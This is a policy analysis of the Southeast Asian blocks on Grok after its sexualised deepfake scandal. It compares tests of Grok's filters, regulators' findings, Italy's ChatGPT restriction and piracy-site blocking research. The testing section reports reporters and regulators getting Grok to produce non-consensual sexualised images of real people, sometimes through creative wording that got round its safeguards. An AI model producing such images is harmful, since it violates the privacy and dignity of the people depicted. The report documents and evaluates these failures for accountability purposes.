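The MCMC had a much easier case to bring against Google than against X and xAI. YouTube was subject to licence conditions, and the regulator had ten months of records on how the company responded. The MCMC also based its claim partly on the staff time it had spent on more than 50,000 harmful items. A claim calculated the same way for Grok would have been very small, since only six of the 17 complaints were formal submissions to the regulator. AsiaOne's *Malaysia regulator seeks $188m damages from Google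 over 'harmful' content* (2026) also notes that Google is a major investor in Malaysia, so it has more to lose there and probably more property that a court could reach.

The lawsuits make it unlikely that the MCMC dropped the Grok case simply because it was afraid to sue a foreign technology company. X's cooperation and the weaker legal basis are better explanations. But the MCMC had filed the Google claims only days before December, and filing them did not show that it could win or collect.

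In November, the regulator asked Anthropic, the American developer of the chatbot Claude, for details about a reported effort to influence voters. It said it would review them before deciding whether to take legal action, according to EconoTimes. Morden (2026) reported in *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response* that the regulator was still waiting for Anthropic's answer on 23 November.

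## Whether Grok stopped making sexual images of real people

Grok's public account on X made far fewer sexual images of real people after the January 2026 restrictions, but other versions of Grok kept making them. Journalists, campaigners and regulators who tested Grok between January and March all found it still produced such images or videos. By June, researchers thought new filters had reduced the number of "undressing" images, though Grok's website still hosted sexual pictures of famous women. Nobody appears to have published a test from Indonesia, Malaysia or the Philippines.

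### Grok's public account on X

The clearest improvement was in Grok's public replies. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen below 10% by 13 and 14 January. The paywall of 9 January also reduced the number of images. Verified users, who pay for a subscription, had made 22% of the images before that date and virtually all of them afterwards. If they carried on at the same rate, the paywall alone cut the number of images by more than three-quarters. AI Forensics objected that X had made money from the restriction instead of removing the capability.

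X Corp reported a smaller improvement. In March it told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but it did not make clear what it was counting. The New York Times had estimated that Grok posted 1.8 million sexualised images in nine days, or about 200,000 a day. Half of that would still be about 100,000 a day. That seems too high given AI Forensics' results, so X Corp was probably counting something narrower, such as posts that its moderators had judged to break the rules.

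Repeating one of the January counts would have better shown whether Grok had stopped. The Center for Countering Digital Hate published one such count, *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), but does not appear to have repeated it.

### Tests of the chatbot, app and website

On 16 January, two days after X announced its ban on edits, the Guardian reported that standalone Grok still turned photos of fully clothed, real women into short videos of them stripping down to bikinis. The newspaper could also post such a video on X with no sign of moderation, and anyone with an account could see it within seconds. X's ban, which covered only Grok's public account, did not stop this. The Amsterdam District Court later quoted the article in its judgment against xAI.

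Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes the most systematic test. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded photos of themselves and one another, fully clothed. They asked the Grok chatbot to show the person in each photo in a sexually provocative or humiliating pose, and told it that the person had not consented.

The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the full results. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok made a sexualised image in 45 of 55 attempts. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. On 27 and 28 January, Grok made sexualised images in 29 of 43 attempts. The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few attempts the difference could be due to chance. xAI did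 not answer when Reuters asked whether it had changed anything between the two rounds.

Grok called the request inappropriate in only seven of the 24 attempts that failed. In others, it gave no answer, showed a general error message or made pictures of somebody else. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so their results don't show how Grok would have handled those requests. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama all declined when the reporters gave them the same or nearly the same requests.

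These results cast doubt on xAI's statement to the Canadian regulator that its filter against sexualised edits had covered all versions of Grok since 14 January, the day Reuters began testing. Either the filter was not yet working or it failed most of the time. One reporter in London got pictures of a male colleague in a bikini, although X had geoblocked such images in Britain. But the geoblock did not cover standalone Grok, and Reuters did not specify which version its reporters used.

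The filters may have worked better for photos of women than for photos of men. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) reports that a journalist at The Verge, a technology site, tested Grok on photos of himself. Grok undressed him in the photos for free in the app, on the website and on X. Engadget thought the safeguards stopped some obvious methods but that users could still get around them with creative wording.

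AI Forensics reported that people could still make sexualised images of individuals with Grok on 20 January. It had also analysed the 2,000 user conversations, most of them sexual, on 19 January, according to Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026). These conversations are weaker evidence of whether the restrictions worked, because some may date from before 14 January and not all the people in them were real.

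In Brazil, the data protection agency, the federal prosecutors and the consumer protection agency tested Grok themselves. On 20 January they sent X recommendations based partly on tests by government institutions, according to Agência Brasil (2026). X replied that it had deleted thousands of posts and suspended hundreds of accounts, according to Citizen Digital's *Brazil orders X to 'immediately' block Grok sexualized deepfakes*. But preliminary tests showed that Grok was still producing sexualised images of children and of adults who had not consented. Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, and National Consumer Secretariat* records that the authorities ruled X's measures insufficient on 11 February. They gave X five business days to document that its fixes worked, and the prosecutors also required monthly reports.

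Offlimits, the Dutch foundation that took xAI to court in Amsterdam, tested Grok on 9 March. It used Grok to turn a photo of a real man into a video of him undressing, and Grok did not check whether he had agreed. Offlimits said this was still possible with both free and paid accounts. On 6 March, the companies' lawyers had "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok allowed such images. On 9 March, they wrote to Offlimits asking for details of its tests.

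The companies retried Offlimits' requests and said that the version of Grok inside X refused them, but the judge found this insufficient. The companies had also argued that nobody could guarantee complete compliance, which was hard to reconcile with their claim that Grok could not make sexual images of children. Offlimits' evidence was a few examples, which don't show how often Grok failed. The judge concluded only that there was reasonable doubt about the safeguards, which was enough for an interim order.

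| Date in 2026 | Who tested | Where | Version of Grok | Attempts or sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–14 January | AI Forensics | Public posts on X | Public account | Sample of posted images | Fewer than 10% showed people in minimal clothing |
| By 16 January | The Guardian | Not reported | Standalone Grok | Not reported | Videos of real women stripping to bikinis |
| 14–16 January | Reuters | US and Britain | Chatbot | 55 | 45 sexualised images |
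| 27–28 January | Reuters | US and Britain | Chatbot | 43 | 29 sexualised images |
| Around early February | The Verge | Not reported | App, website and X | Not reported | Grok undressed the male reporter |
| By 11 February | Brazilian authorities | Brazil | Not reported | Not reported | Sexualised images of adults and children |
| 9 March | Offlimits | Netherlands | Free and paid accounts | A few examples | Video undressing a real man |
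| June | WIRED | Not reported | Public links on Grok's website | Hundreds of links | Dozens of sexualised images and videos |

WIRED's June investigation looked mainly at material hosted on Grok's website. Reporters reviewed hundreds of public links and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos of famous women, including the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Some showed full nudity or sex acts. The material disappeared after WIRED contacted the companies.

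The website did not show when users had made these images, so some may have been older than the safeguards. Others had appeared on X only days before. Grok also keeps users' images private by default, so WIRED could see only those that people had chosen to share. Reporters can recognise a celebrity in such an image, but they usually could not tell whether a less famous woman was a real person.

The same investigation contains the best evidence of improvement. Researchers told WIRED that filters added since January seemed to have reduced the number of images that undress real people, and fewer of them were appearing on X. Users on Reddit and deepfake forums were complaining about the tighter limits. But Henry Ajder, who has studied sexual deepfakes for nearly a decade, said that Grok was still below the standard of other mainstream tools.

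xAI has a harder filtering problem than most of its rivals because it allows more sexual material. Musk has said that Grok is supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults. The filters therefore have to work out whether a person is real, whereas a company that refuses all nudity can skip that step. SpaceX warned investors in May that Grok's more permissive modes could lead to "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery", and it set aside $530 million for legal liabilities connected with Grok.

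No known test is more recent than June, and xAI may well have changed its filters since then. Jess Asato's lawsuit in Britain may eventually produce newer evidence. In July she asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*. She also wants xAI to delete the images of her, according to Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026).

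### The Canadian findings

On 11 June, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada published the most detailed official assessment of Grok's safeguards. It found that X Corp and xAI had broken Canadian privacy law by using people's personal information to make sexualised deepfakes without valid consent. The companies said users were mainly responsible. The regulator disagreed because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it to the public as part of their business.

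The regulator traced the failure to decisions made before the surge. xAI had assessed Grok's privacy risks and rated the occasional production of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk, but it had not considered that large numbers of users might make them at once. It also had not assessed Grok's public account separately, because it regarded the account as another way to reach existing services. But the account's pictures are public, so they can do much more harm than pictures made in a private chat.

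The regulator also considered the companies' response too slow. They started their crisis protocol on 28 December but took more than ten days to introduce the main technical measures. By June they had several layers of safeguards but had not shown that these worked. xAI supplied no figures on how well its measures worked in standalone Grok.

The regulator recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine on all their products until they could prove it was safe. They refused, saying their new safeguards made suspension unnecessary. The regulator could not force them to accept, and the commissioner asked for stronger powers, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*.

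The regulator relied on public information and the companies' written answers, and its report describes no tests of its own. Its finding is therefore that, five months after the surge, the companies had not proved their safeguards worked, even though the regulator had asked them for evidence.

### What this means for Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines

Komdigi and the MCMC had promised to keep checking on Grok, and the CICC said it had already done so. Since February, none of the three governments appears to have published a monitoring report, issued a new warning about Grok or blocked it again.

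This silence could mean that Grok has stopped making sexual images of real people in the three countries, that officials found problems and dealt with them privately, or that officials stopped looking. A lack of complaints would not show that Grok had stopped, since the MCMC had recorded only 17 complaints about it at the height of the scandal.

Tests in other countries give reason to doubt that X Corp's measures worked in Indonesia. The company's letter to Indonesia seems to have listed mostly worldwide measures, so if those failed in London or Amsterdam, they probably failed in Jakarta too. The main exception would be a stricter geoblock for Indonesia, which a local test could have checked for, but neither X nor the ministry has announced one.

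The timing of Reuters' tests is also awkward for the governments. Fahmi said on 23 January that several of X's measures worked. Reuters began its second round of tests four days later, and Grok complied in two-thirds of cases. Reuters published its results on 3 February, two days after Indonesia restored access. Komdigi had threatened a new block but does not appear to have responded publicly. It could have argued that tests in Britain and the United States did not prove a violation in Indonesia, but it could easily have repeated them, since they took only nine reporters and fewer than 100 requests.

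People in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines have only X's assurances about Grok. In Brazil, authorities asked for changes, tested the result, rejected the company's account and demanded monthly reports within about three weeks, without blocking Grok. Their orders did not guarantee that Grok would improve, but they gave the public some evidence about whether X had done what it promised.

Even if Grok refused every request in a local test, users abroad might still be able to make sexual images of women in these countries. The Dublin Rape Crisis Centre (2026) had pointed out this weakness of geoblocking on 15 January. To find out how Grok behaved abroad, a ministry would need to work with foreign regulators or demand the companies' worldwide figures.

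### Moving to other tools

People who can't use Grok to make sexual images of real people can look for another tool. An opinion article in The Journal, an Irish news site, argues that restricting one tool leads others to emerge and that harmful content moves when a platform tightens its rules. *Sexualized images on X*, by AlgorithmWatch, a European group that monitors automated systems, points to other sexualisation tools available through app stores and Meta's platforms. Indonesia had such alternatives too, including the Face Swap tool in Freya Jayawardana's police complaint and the 19 apps that Mafindo's head wanted blocked.

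Nobody has measured how many people switched from Grok to other services because of the blocks. Genevieve Oh's January figures suggest that most of Grok's output did not move to dedicated websites, since the five leading sites would have had to grow about 85-fold to replace it. Those sites might still have attracted many of the most determined users, and Oh's figures do not cover every app or private service.

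It was also difficult to get sexual images of real people from the best-known rival chatbots, at least with simple requests. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama all rejected Reuters' requests in January. In June, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude blocked WIRED's requests, though Gemini accepted one and rejected another.

The easiest alternatives to Grok's public account were Grok's website and Grok Imagine, which AI Forensics found people could use to get around the restrictions on X. Where the national blocks worked, they made this harder until the governments lifted them. After that, the only remaining barriers were xAI's own filters and paywalls.

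### Prosecuting users

Nana Nwachukwu, who researches AI governance, argues that blocking Grok does not address the underlying problem and that governments should prosecute the people who make the images. A block does not remove the people who want to humiliate women or the pictures they have already posted. FIRE, an American free-speech group, also favours prosecution. It opposed proposals to ban X in Britain and the European Union because a ban would silence millions of people who had done nothing wrong. That objection applies less strongly to the three Southeast Asian blocks, which left X open.

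Supporters of restrictions can reply that many users abuse a tool only because it is easy. Grok on X removed the cost and effort that earlier undressing software usually required. Someone who joins in because others are requesting sexual images under a stranger's photo may not bother to find a specialist website, pay for it and post the result. The drop in such images from Grok's public account fits this argument, although xAI added filters at about the same time as the paywall.

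This is a better argument for changing Grok than for blocking it at internet providers. The public account was the easiest version to use for casual abuse, and xAI's paywall and filters applied to it while the blocks did not.

Prosecution also has practical limits. Police could not investigate millions of images one by one, many users hide behind false names, and some live in another country. The Journal's article argues that the volume of online abuse in general has outgrown what police forces can handle. But a few well-publicised convictions might deter people who assume that nobody will trace them. Paywalls could make users easier to trace, since subscribers usually leave payment details. X Corp told the Canadian regulator that it had reported some accounts to the police.

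No arrest or prosecution over a Grok image appears to have been reported in any of the three countries, and neither the Indonesian police investigation nor Freya's complaint is known to have led to charges. Malaysian police could act against sexual deepfakes when a suspect lived nearby, as the Johor arrest in 2025 showed. But there is no report that police in Malaysia or the Philippines tried to identify the user, apparently in the Philippines, who had Grok alter Azira Aziz's picture.

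## What earlier blocks of AI services and websites achieved

Nobody appears to have published a study comparing people in the three countries that blocked Grok with similar people who kept their access. Researchers have made such comparisons for Italy, where ChatGPT was unavailable for about four weeks in 2023, and for Britain, where courts made internet providers block piracy sites. Neither case involved sexual deepfakes, but both give some idea of what people do when they lose a service.

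### Italy's restriction of ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. ChatGPT had suffered a data breach ten days earlier. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), a later decision in the case, the Garante objected that some of ChatGPT's information about people was wrong and that nothing checked users' ages, although the service was meant for people over 13. It also saw no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train the system.

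OpenAI itself geoblocked users in Italy, according to IRIS Merlin, a European database of media law, so Italian internet providers did not have to block anything. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines had providers block Grok against its developer's wishes.

The two sides met by video on 5 April. Six days later, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions, seven of which OpenAI had to meet by 30 April. They included:

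- a public notice explaining how OpenAI used personal data for training
- ways for people to object to this use and to have false information about them corrected or deleted
- a new legal basis for training on users' data
- an age check for everyone connecting from Italy

The other two conditions were a media campaign by 15 May and a plan for stricter age checks by 31 May.

Pressure from Italy also led to some changes elsewhere in Europe. When ChatGPT returned on 28 April, OpenAI promised a tool to check ages at sign-up in Italy and a form that let people across the European Union object to the use of their data for training, ThePrint reported. Users throughout Europe could also keep their chats out of the training data, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*.

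Because the Garante published its conditions and deadlines, outsiders could compare them with what OpenAI did. None of the three governments that blocked Grok published a comparable list. But some of the Italian conditions were modest. The first age check, for example, relied on the age that users typed in.

The Garante had less success with its later penalty. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI 15 million euros, partly because it found that the company had not run the required media campaign. After more than a year of litigation, a Rome court annulled the decision on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The court found that the Garante should have handed over the case because Ireland's regulator had become the lead authority for OpenAI in February 2024 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The ruling did not affect the 2023 emergency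 restriction, which had got results within a month.

### The effect on Italian programmers

David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University in Australia, used the restriction as a natural experiment. The first version of their paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50% in the first two business days, a figure that is still widely quoted.

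That figure covers one measure of activity in one group of users. The economists studied about 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new software release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 2.4%. The economists found no clear change in broader measures of activity or among users who listed no organisation.

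The economists later replaced that paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which used data on more than 36,000 GitHub users and added Spain to the comparison group. The study compared the change in Italy with the change in the other three countries, using Monday to Thursday in the weeks before and after the restriction. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes influences that all four countries shared, such as the approach of Easter.

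The study found no clear effect on overall output. Italian users closed fewer "issues", which are reported bugs or tasks. Their chance of closing one on a given day fell by about 0.45 percentage points, compared with an average of 1.4%. Less experienced users, defined as those who opened their accounts in 2017 or later, became more productive. They were about 10% more likely to do some productive work on each of the first two business days after the block, and project owners accepted more of their code.

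Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that they struggled to correct, but also consider that it may simply have distracted them. Both explanations concern ChatGPT as it was in spring 2023, and coding models have improved so much since then that the result is a poor guide to the effects of a similar restriction in 2026.

Another study, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimates that productivity among the Italian users it covered fell by 8.7% in the first week. One study found no overall effect and another found a moderate fall, so the effect on programmers' productivity remains uncertain. The often-quoted 50% is the weakest of these figures, because its authors have replaced the paper it came from.

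### How many people got around the restriction

Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for signs that Italians were evading the restriction. They used data from other EU countries to estimate how many VPN searches Italy would have had without it. On Monday 3 April, the first working day of the restriction, Google searches about VPNs were 52.2 percentage points above that estimate. Over the week they averaged 20.6 points above it, and most of the increase disappeared within days.

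These points are on Google's relative scale for search interest, so they do not measure the share of Italian users who looked for a VPN. The economists also checked Tor, a free network that hides where a user is connecting from. Use of its unlisted entry points, which are harder for websites to recognise, rose by roughly 9% over the week, while use of its ordinary entry points barely changed.

Kreitmeir and Raschky interpret the brief surge in searches as people looking for a way around the restriction and finding one, but people who gave up would also have stopped searching. *Beyond Code* shows that VPN searches returned to their earlier level after the restriction ended, which is consistent with people wanting VPNs to reach ChatGPT. Neither study measures how many ChatGPT users kept their access.

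Many employers prohibit VPNs and Tor on work computers, as Kreitmeir and Raschky point out, so some programmers could not easily use them. Someone making sexual images of a neighbour on a private phone does not face that restriction. But ChatGPT was useful to people every day, while a person who had tried Grok's image editing once or twice may not have wanted to set up a VPN for it.

Age-check laws for pornography sites have also increased interest in VPNs. When Pornhub blocked visitors from several American states instead of checking their ages, searches there rose for VPNs and for a large rival that had not complied. In Britain, VPN apps went to the top of Apple's download chart when compulsory age checks began in July 2025. These laws affected many popular sites at once, so they probably gave far more people a reason to get a VPN than a block on one chatbot would.

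### DeepSeek and Clothoff

Italy's restriction of ChatGPT worked because OpenAI cooperated. The Garante's action against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek shows what can happen when a company does not accept that the law applies to it.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek's two Chinese operating companies for information on 28 January 2025. They replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market, that European data protection law did not cover them, and that they had removed their app from Italian app stores. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Its officials checked the service that day and found that the app was no longer in Apple's and Google's stores but the website still worked, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025). People who already had accounts could still log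 in.

DeepSeek had therefore withdrawn only one means of access to its service. The Garante announced that it had "blocked" DeepSeek, but weeks later Italians could still use the website and any copies of the app they had already downloaded, Longo reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* for the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore.

The regulator then wrote to an association of internet providers to point out the violation. It could not order providers to block DeepSeek because Italian law gave it no such power in privacy cases, although the law requires them to block sites for copyright infringement and illegal betting. The association did not block the service, and Italy's largest providers were not members. The Garante told Longo that without a way to block an unlawful service, "it becomes impossible to enforce our measures".

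Malaysia had the opposite problem with Grok. The MCMC could give orders to internet providers but had less control over the companies behind the chatbot. A regulator that can act against only the internet providers or only the company depends heavily on the company's cooperation to stop using people's data or to change what its product generates.

The Garante's next major order concerned Clothoff, a service much closer to Grok's image editing. The app and website turn photos of clothed people into fake nudes. On 1 October 2025 the Garante ordered the operator, a company in the British Virgin Islands, to stop processing Italian users' data. *The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks ClothOff* (Liguori and Ciapparelli, 2025) lists the violations. The company had not effectively prevented children from using the service or stopped users from uploading photos of children. It marked its pictures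 "Fake", but the word was hardly visible and easy to remove.

Despite the article's title, the order was addressed to the company, and there is no public evidence that providers blocked the site. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether Italians could still use it, so it is impossible to tell whether the order prevented any fake nudes. The DeepSeek case gives reason to doubt that an order to a small offshore company would be enough by itself.

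The Garante also warned people who use services such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff that making and sharing deepfakes without consent could be a crime and a serious breach of privacy law, according to its *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026). In 2025 it referred 54 cases to the criminal authorities over sexual images or videos spread without consent. According to a bill before Italy's lower house, the Camera dei deputati, victims of deepfakes still had no urgent procedure of their own and had to use one designed for a different problem.

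### Turkey's order against Grok's posts

In July 2025, six months before Indonesia blocked Grok, a court in Ankara ordered a block on certain Grok posts after the chatbot insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and religious values. Grok itself remained available in Turkey, and Indonesia later became the first country to block the chatbot.

Internet providers can't block individual posts on X, so an order of this kind usually depends on X hiding the posts from users in Turkey (geoblocking). It applies only to existing posts and does not prevent Grok from writing new insults. xAI was removing some of Grok's posts that week because of a wider scandal over antisemitic replies, so the effect of the Turkish order is difficult to isolate.

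A similar order in January 2026 would have done little to help the women in Grok's pictures. Officials would have had to find each picture before listing it, and copies could still have circulated elsewhere.

### Indonesia's earlier blocks

Indonesia had more experience than Italy or Turkey in making internet providers block a large service and then negotiating with the company. Its communications ministry had done this several times before it blocked Grok, and did so again with Wikipedia's login system a few weeks after restoring access to Grok.

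| Service | In force | Length | Ministry's reason | What the company or foundation conceded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram, web version | 14 July to 10 August 2017 | 27 days | Terrorist propaganda | A direct channel for the ministry's requests and moderators who knew Indonesian |
| TikTok | 3 to 10 July 2018 | About a week | Pornography and other material harmful to children | Removal of the material and local moderators |
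| Steam and Yahoo | 30 July to 2 August 2022 | 3 days | Failure to register | Registration |
| Wikipedia's login system | 25 February to 30 April 2026 | 64 days | Failure to register | Registration |

In each case the operator gave the ministry something it had asked for. Most of these concessions concerned how the operator would deal with the ministry. No published study appears to have measured whether Indonesians saw less terrorist propaganda on Telegram after August 2017, or whether children saw less pornography on TikTok after July 2018.

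Registration is the easiest concession to check, because a company is either on the ministry's register or not. Promises to moderate content better, such as those from Telegram and TikTok, are much vaguer, and so is X Corp's letter about Grok.

The 2022 blocks also immediately harmed people who had done nothing wrong. PayPal was among the blocked services, and the ministry temporarily reopened it so that customers could withdraw their money.

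The Wikipedia case offers some support for the view that threatening a larger block can work better than keeping a small one in place. The login block stopped people from signing in or creating accounts, but they could still read articles. It lasted seven weeks without a settlement. On 16 April the ministry announced that it would block Wikipedia and its sister projects entirely within seven working days. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs them, registered, and the ministry restored logins on 30 April. The threat probably prompted the registration, but the foundation may already have been preparing to register.

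The sequence was similar with Grok, whose owners also moved faster when threatened with a block on X than when only Grok was blocked. Telegram and TikTok had reason to settle too, because they stood to lose many Indonesian users.

### Blocking one piracy site and blocking many

The most detailed evidence on how users respond to blocks comes from Britain. Internet providers there blocked The Pirate Bay, then the dominant piracy site, in 2012, followed by 19 sites in 2013 and 53 in 2014. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2019) examines all three rounds.

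The Technology Policy Institute's *The Effectiveness of Site Blocking as an Anti-Piracy Strategy* describes studies that compared people who had used the blocked sites with people who had not. The non-users lost little or nothing when the block began, so changes in their behaviour showed what would probably have happened without it. The data on the 2014 block covered more than 50,000 British internet users, according to Copyright Evidence's *Danaher, Smith and Telang (2016)*.

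Blocking The Pirate Bay alone reduced total piracy only slightly, according to earlier research by Danaher, Smith and Telang, which they cite in *Website Blocking Revisited* (2016). The site's users visited other piracy sites and VPN sites more often, and they did not watch more through legal services.

The larger blocks had a much stronger effect. After the 2013 block, former users of the 19 sites increased their use of paid streaming by an average of 12% relative to the comparison group. After the 2014 block of 53 sites, use of legal subscription sites rose by between 7% and 12%, according to the published version of the study (Danaher and Hersh, 2020). Visits to the blocked sites fell by 90%, and total piracy among affected users fell by 22%, according to TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Interest in VPNs, Research Shows* (2020).

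The two percentages differ because people had also been using piracy sites that remained open. The researchers found no increase in visits to those sites. If that is right, the 53 blocked sites had accounted for only about a quarter of these users' piracy, since a 90% cut in a quarter of the total reduces the total by roughly 22%.

Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference between the rounds to the effort of finding alternatives. Users can easily replace one blocked site, but when dozens disappear together, they have to search for longer and learn to use unfamiliar sites, and some don't bother. The heaviest users of the blocked sites tried harder to get around the 2014 block. For every ten extra visits someone had made to those sites beforehand, their visits to VPN sites rose by an additional 30%, though this result was only marginally significant.

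One reason for caution is that the researchers' centre at Carnegie Mellon University receives gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America, which represents film studios. Danaher, Smith and Telang (2018) disclose the gifts and state that the association had no control over the research. The studies also followed people for only a few months, so some may have returned to piracy later, a limitation that Danaher acknowledged in TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*.

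The Grok blocks looked more like the Pirate Bay block than the later British blocks. Each government blocked one well-known service but left Grok on X and other undressing tools available. Indonesia's proposal to block 19 other "nudification" apps was closer to the approach that worked in Britain. People who pirate films can pay to watch them legally instead, but there is no legal way to get a fake nude of an unwilling classmate, so some would-be users might give up altogether, while others might look harder for another tool.

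### A worked estimate

These cases suggest four conditions for a provider-level block to prevent a harmful picture. The person making it must be in the blocking country, must use a route that providers have actually blocked, must not get around the block, and must not switch to another tool. As a rough formula:

Share of harm prevented = share caused by domestic users × share of their use on blocked routes × share who do not circumvent × share who do not switch tools

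For simplicity, we assume that every picture does equal harm. Nobody has measured any of the four shares for Grok, so **all the values here are invented**. The last column shows the result if one share rose to 100% and the others stayed the same.

| Factor | Invented value | Harm prevented if this factor were 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Harm caused by domestic users | 50% | 12.6% |
| Their use on blocked routes | 30% | 21.0% |
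| Users who do not circumvent | 70% | 9.0% |
| Remaining users who do not switch tools | 60% | 10.5% |

With the starting values, the block prevents 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 6.3% of the harm. The result is small because the four values are multiplied together, though none of them looks especially low.

Halving any one of the shares halves the result. The smallest share has the most room for improvement, and in this example that is the share of use on blocked routes. Blocking every route to Grok would raise the result from 6.3% to 21%, while stopping every user from getting a VPN would raise it only to 9%.

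The share of use that went through blocked routes probably mattered most in the real cases too, because all three governments left Grok on X open. For pictures that people requested from Grok's public account, that share was close to zero. If it were 5% and the other invented values stayed the same, the block would prevent about 1% of the harm. For pictures made on Grok's website or app, a thorough block might cover 90% of use and prevent about 19% of the harm. So the same block could look useless or fairly useful, depending on which pictures someone counted.

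Leaving X open also affects the last factor, because a person who can't reach Grok's website can still use Grok on X, which is easier than finding an unfamiliar undressing app.

The estimate can be too optimistic if heavy users are more likely than others to get around the block. Suppose that a fifth of users make four-fifths of the pictures, and that half of these heavy users get a VPN, compared with a tenth of everyone else. Then 82% of users do not circumvent the block, but they make only 58% of the pictures. The formula should use the 58%. A British finding that frequent visitors to piracy sites showed more interest in VPNs suggests that this problem is real, although it doesn't provide the right figures for Grok.

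A national block cannot prevent harm caused by users abroad. If domestic users cause half the harm, even a perfect block on every access route and every rival tool can prevent only half of it.

The formula leaves out any changes the company makes in response to a block. With these invented values, a worldwide filter that stopped one picture in ten would prevent more harm than the block. Italy's restriction of ChatGPT led OpenAI to give people across Europe new ways to keep their data out of training. A government that expected a similar result could reasonably accept a block that some people could get around.

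## Why Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines acted first

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines probably acted first because officials there could order a block within days and had few other ways to pressure X Corp and xAI. This is an inference from how other governments responded to the same images, since none of the three appears to have published a full account of its decision. Religious conservatism, concern for children, imitation and the minor consequences of losing Grok may also have contributed.

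### What other governments did instead

Among the governments that left Grok running, Britain went furthest in threatening a ban. Its media regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January. Four days later the prime minister, Keir Starmer, said he had asked for "all options to be on the table", and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that if Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. Techdirt's *State Department Threatens UK Over Grok Investigation* reports that the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told Parliament that Ofcom can also ask a court to block X.

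The American government warned Britain against banning X. On 13 January Sarah Rogers, the State Department's under-secretary for public diplomacy, told GB News that "nothing is off the table". The department was considering whether to bar British officials from travelling to the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *US issues stark warning to UK over potential ban of Musk's X*, which cites the Telegraph. The Independent's *US warns UK against 'Russia-style' ban on Musk's X* reports that Rogers also accused Britain of considering a "Russia-style X ban" to protect people from bikini pictures.

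Ofcom had opened its inquiry the day before Rogers spoke, so these threats don't explain why Britain began with one, though they may have made a later ban on X less attractive. The threats came too late to deter Indonesia and Malaysia. They also didn't stop the Philippines, an American treaty ally, which announced its block two days after Rogers's interview.

No similar American threat against the three Southeast Asian governments appears to have been reported. One reason may be that they blocked only Grok, while British ministers were discussing a ban on all of X. The State Department said a ban would be an attack on free speech, an objection that is much stronger against blocking a social network than against blocking Grok alone.

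The European Commission ordered X to preserve all its documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to Shareef's *What Indonesia and Malaysia's Grok ban teaches Small States*. Such an order protects evidence for a later case but does not change what Grok produces. The Commission announced an investigation on 26 January, while Indonesia's block was still in force.

French ministers reported Grok's images to prosecutors on 2 January. Clara Chappaz, France's ambassador for AI and digital affairs, would not say whether France might block Grok. She hoped the courts would act quickly and urged victims to take legal action, according to Indonesia Tribune's *It's a Scam* (2026). In France, making a sexual deepfake without consent carries up to three years in prison and a fine of 75,000 euros. Investigators searched X's Paris offices on 3 February.

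Shareef writes that India's IT ministry gave X a 72-hour ultimatum. X had reportedly given India assurances by 11 January, the day after Indonesia's block began, so India had less reason to impose a block.

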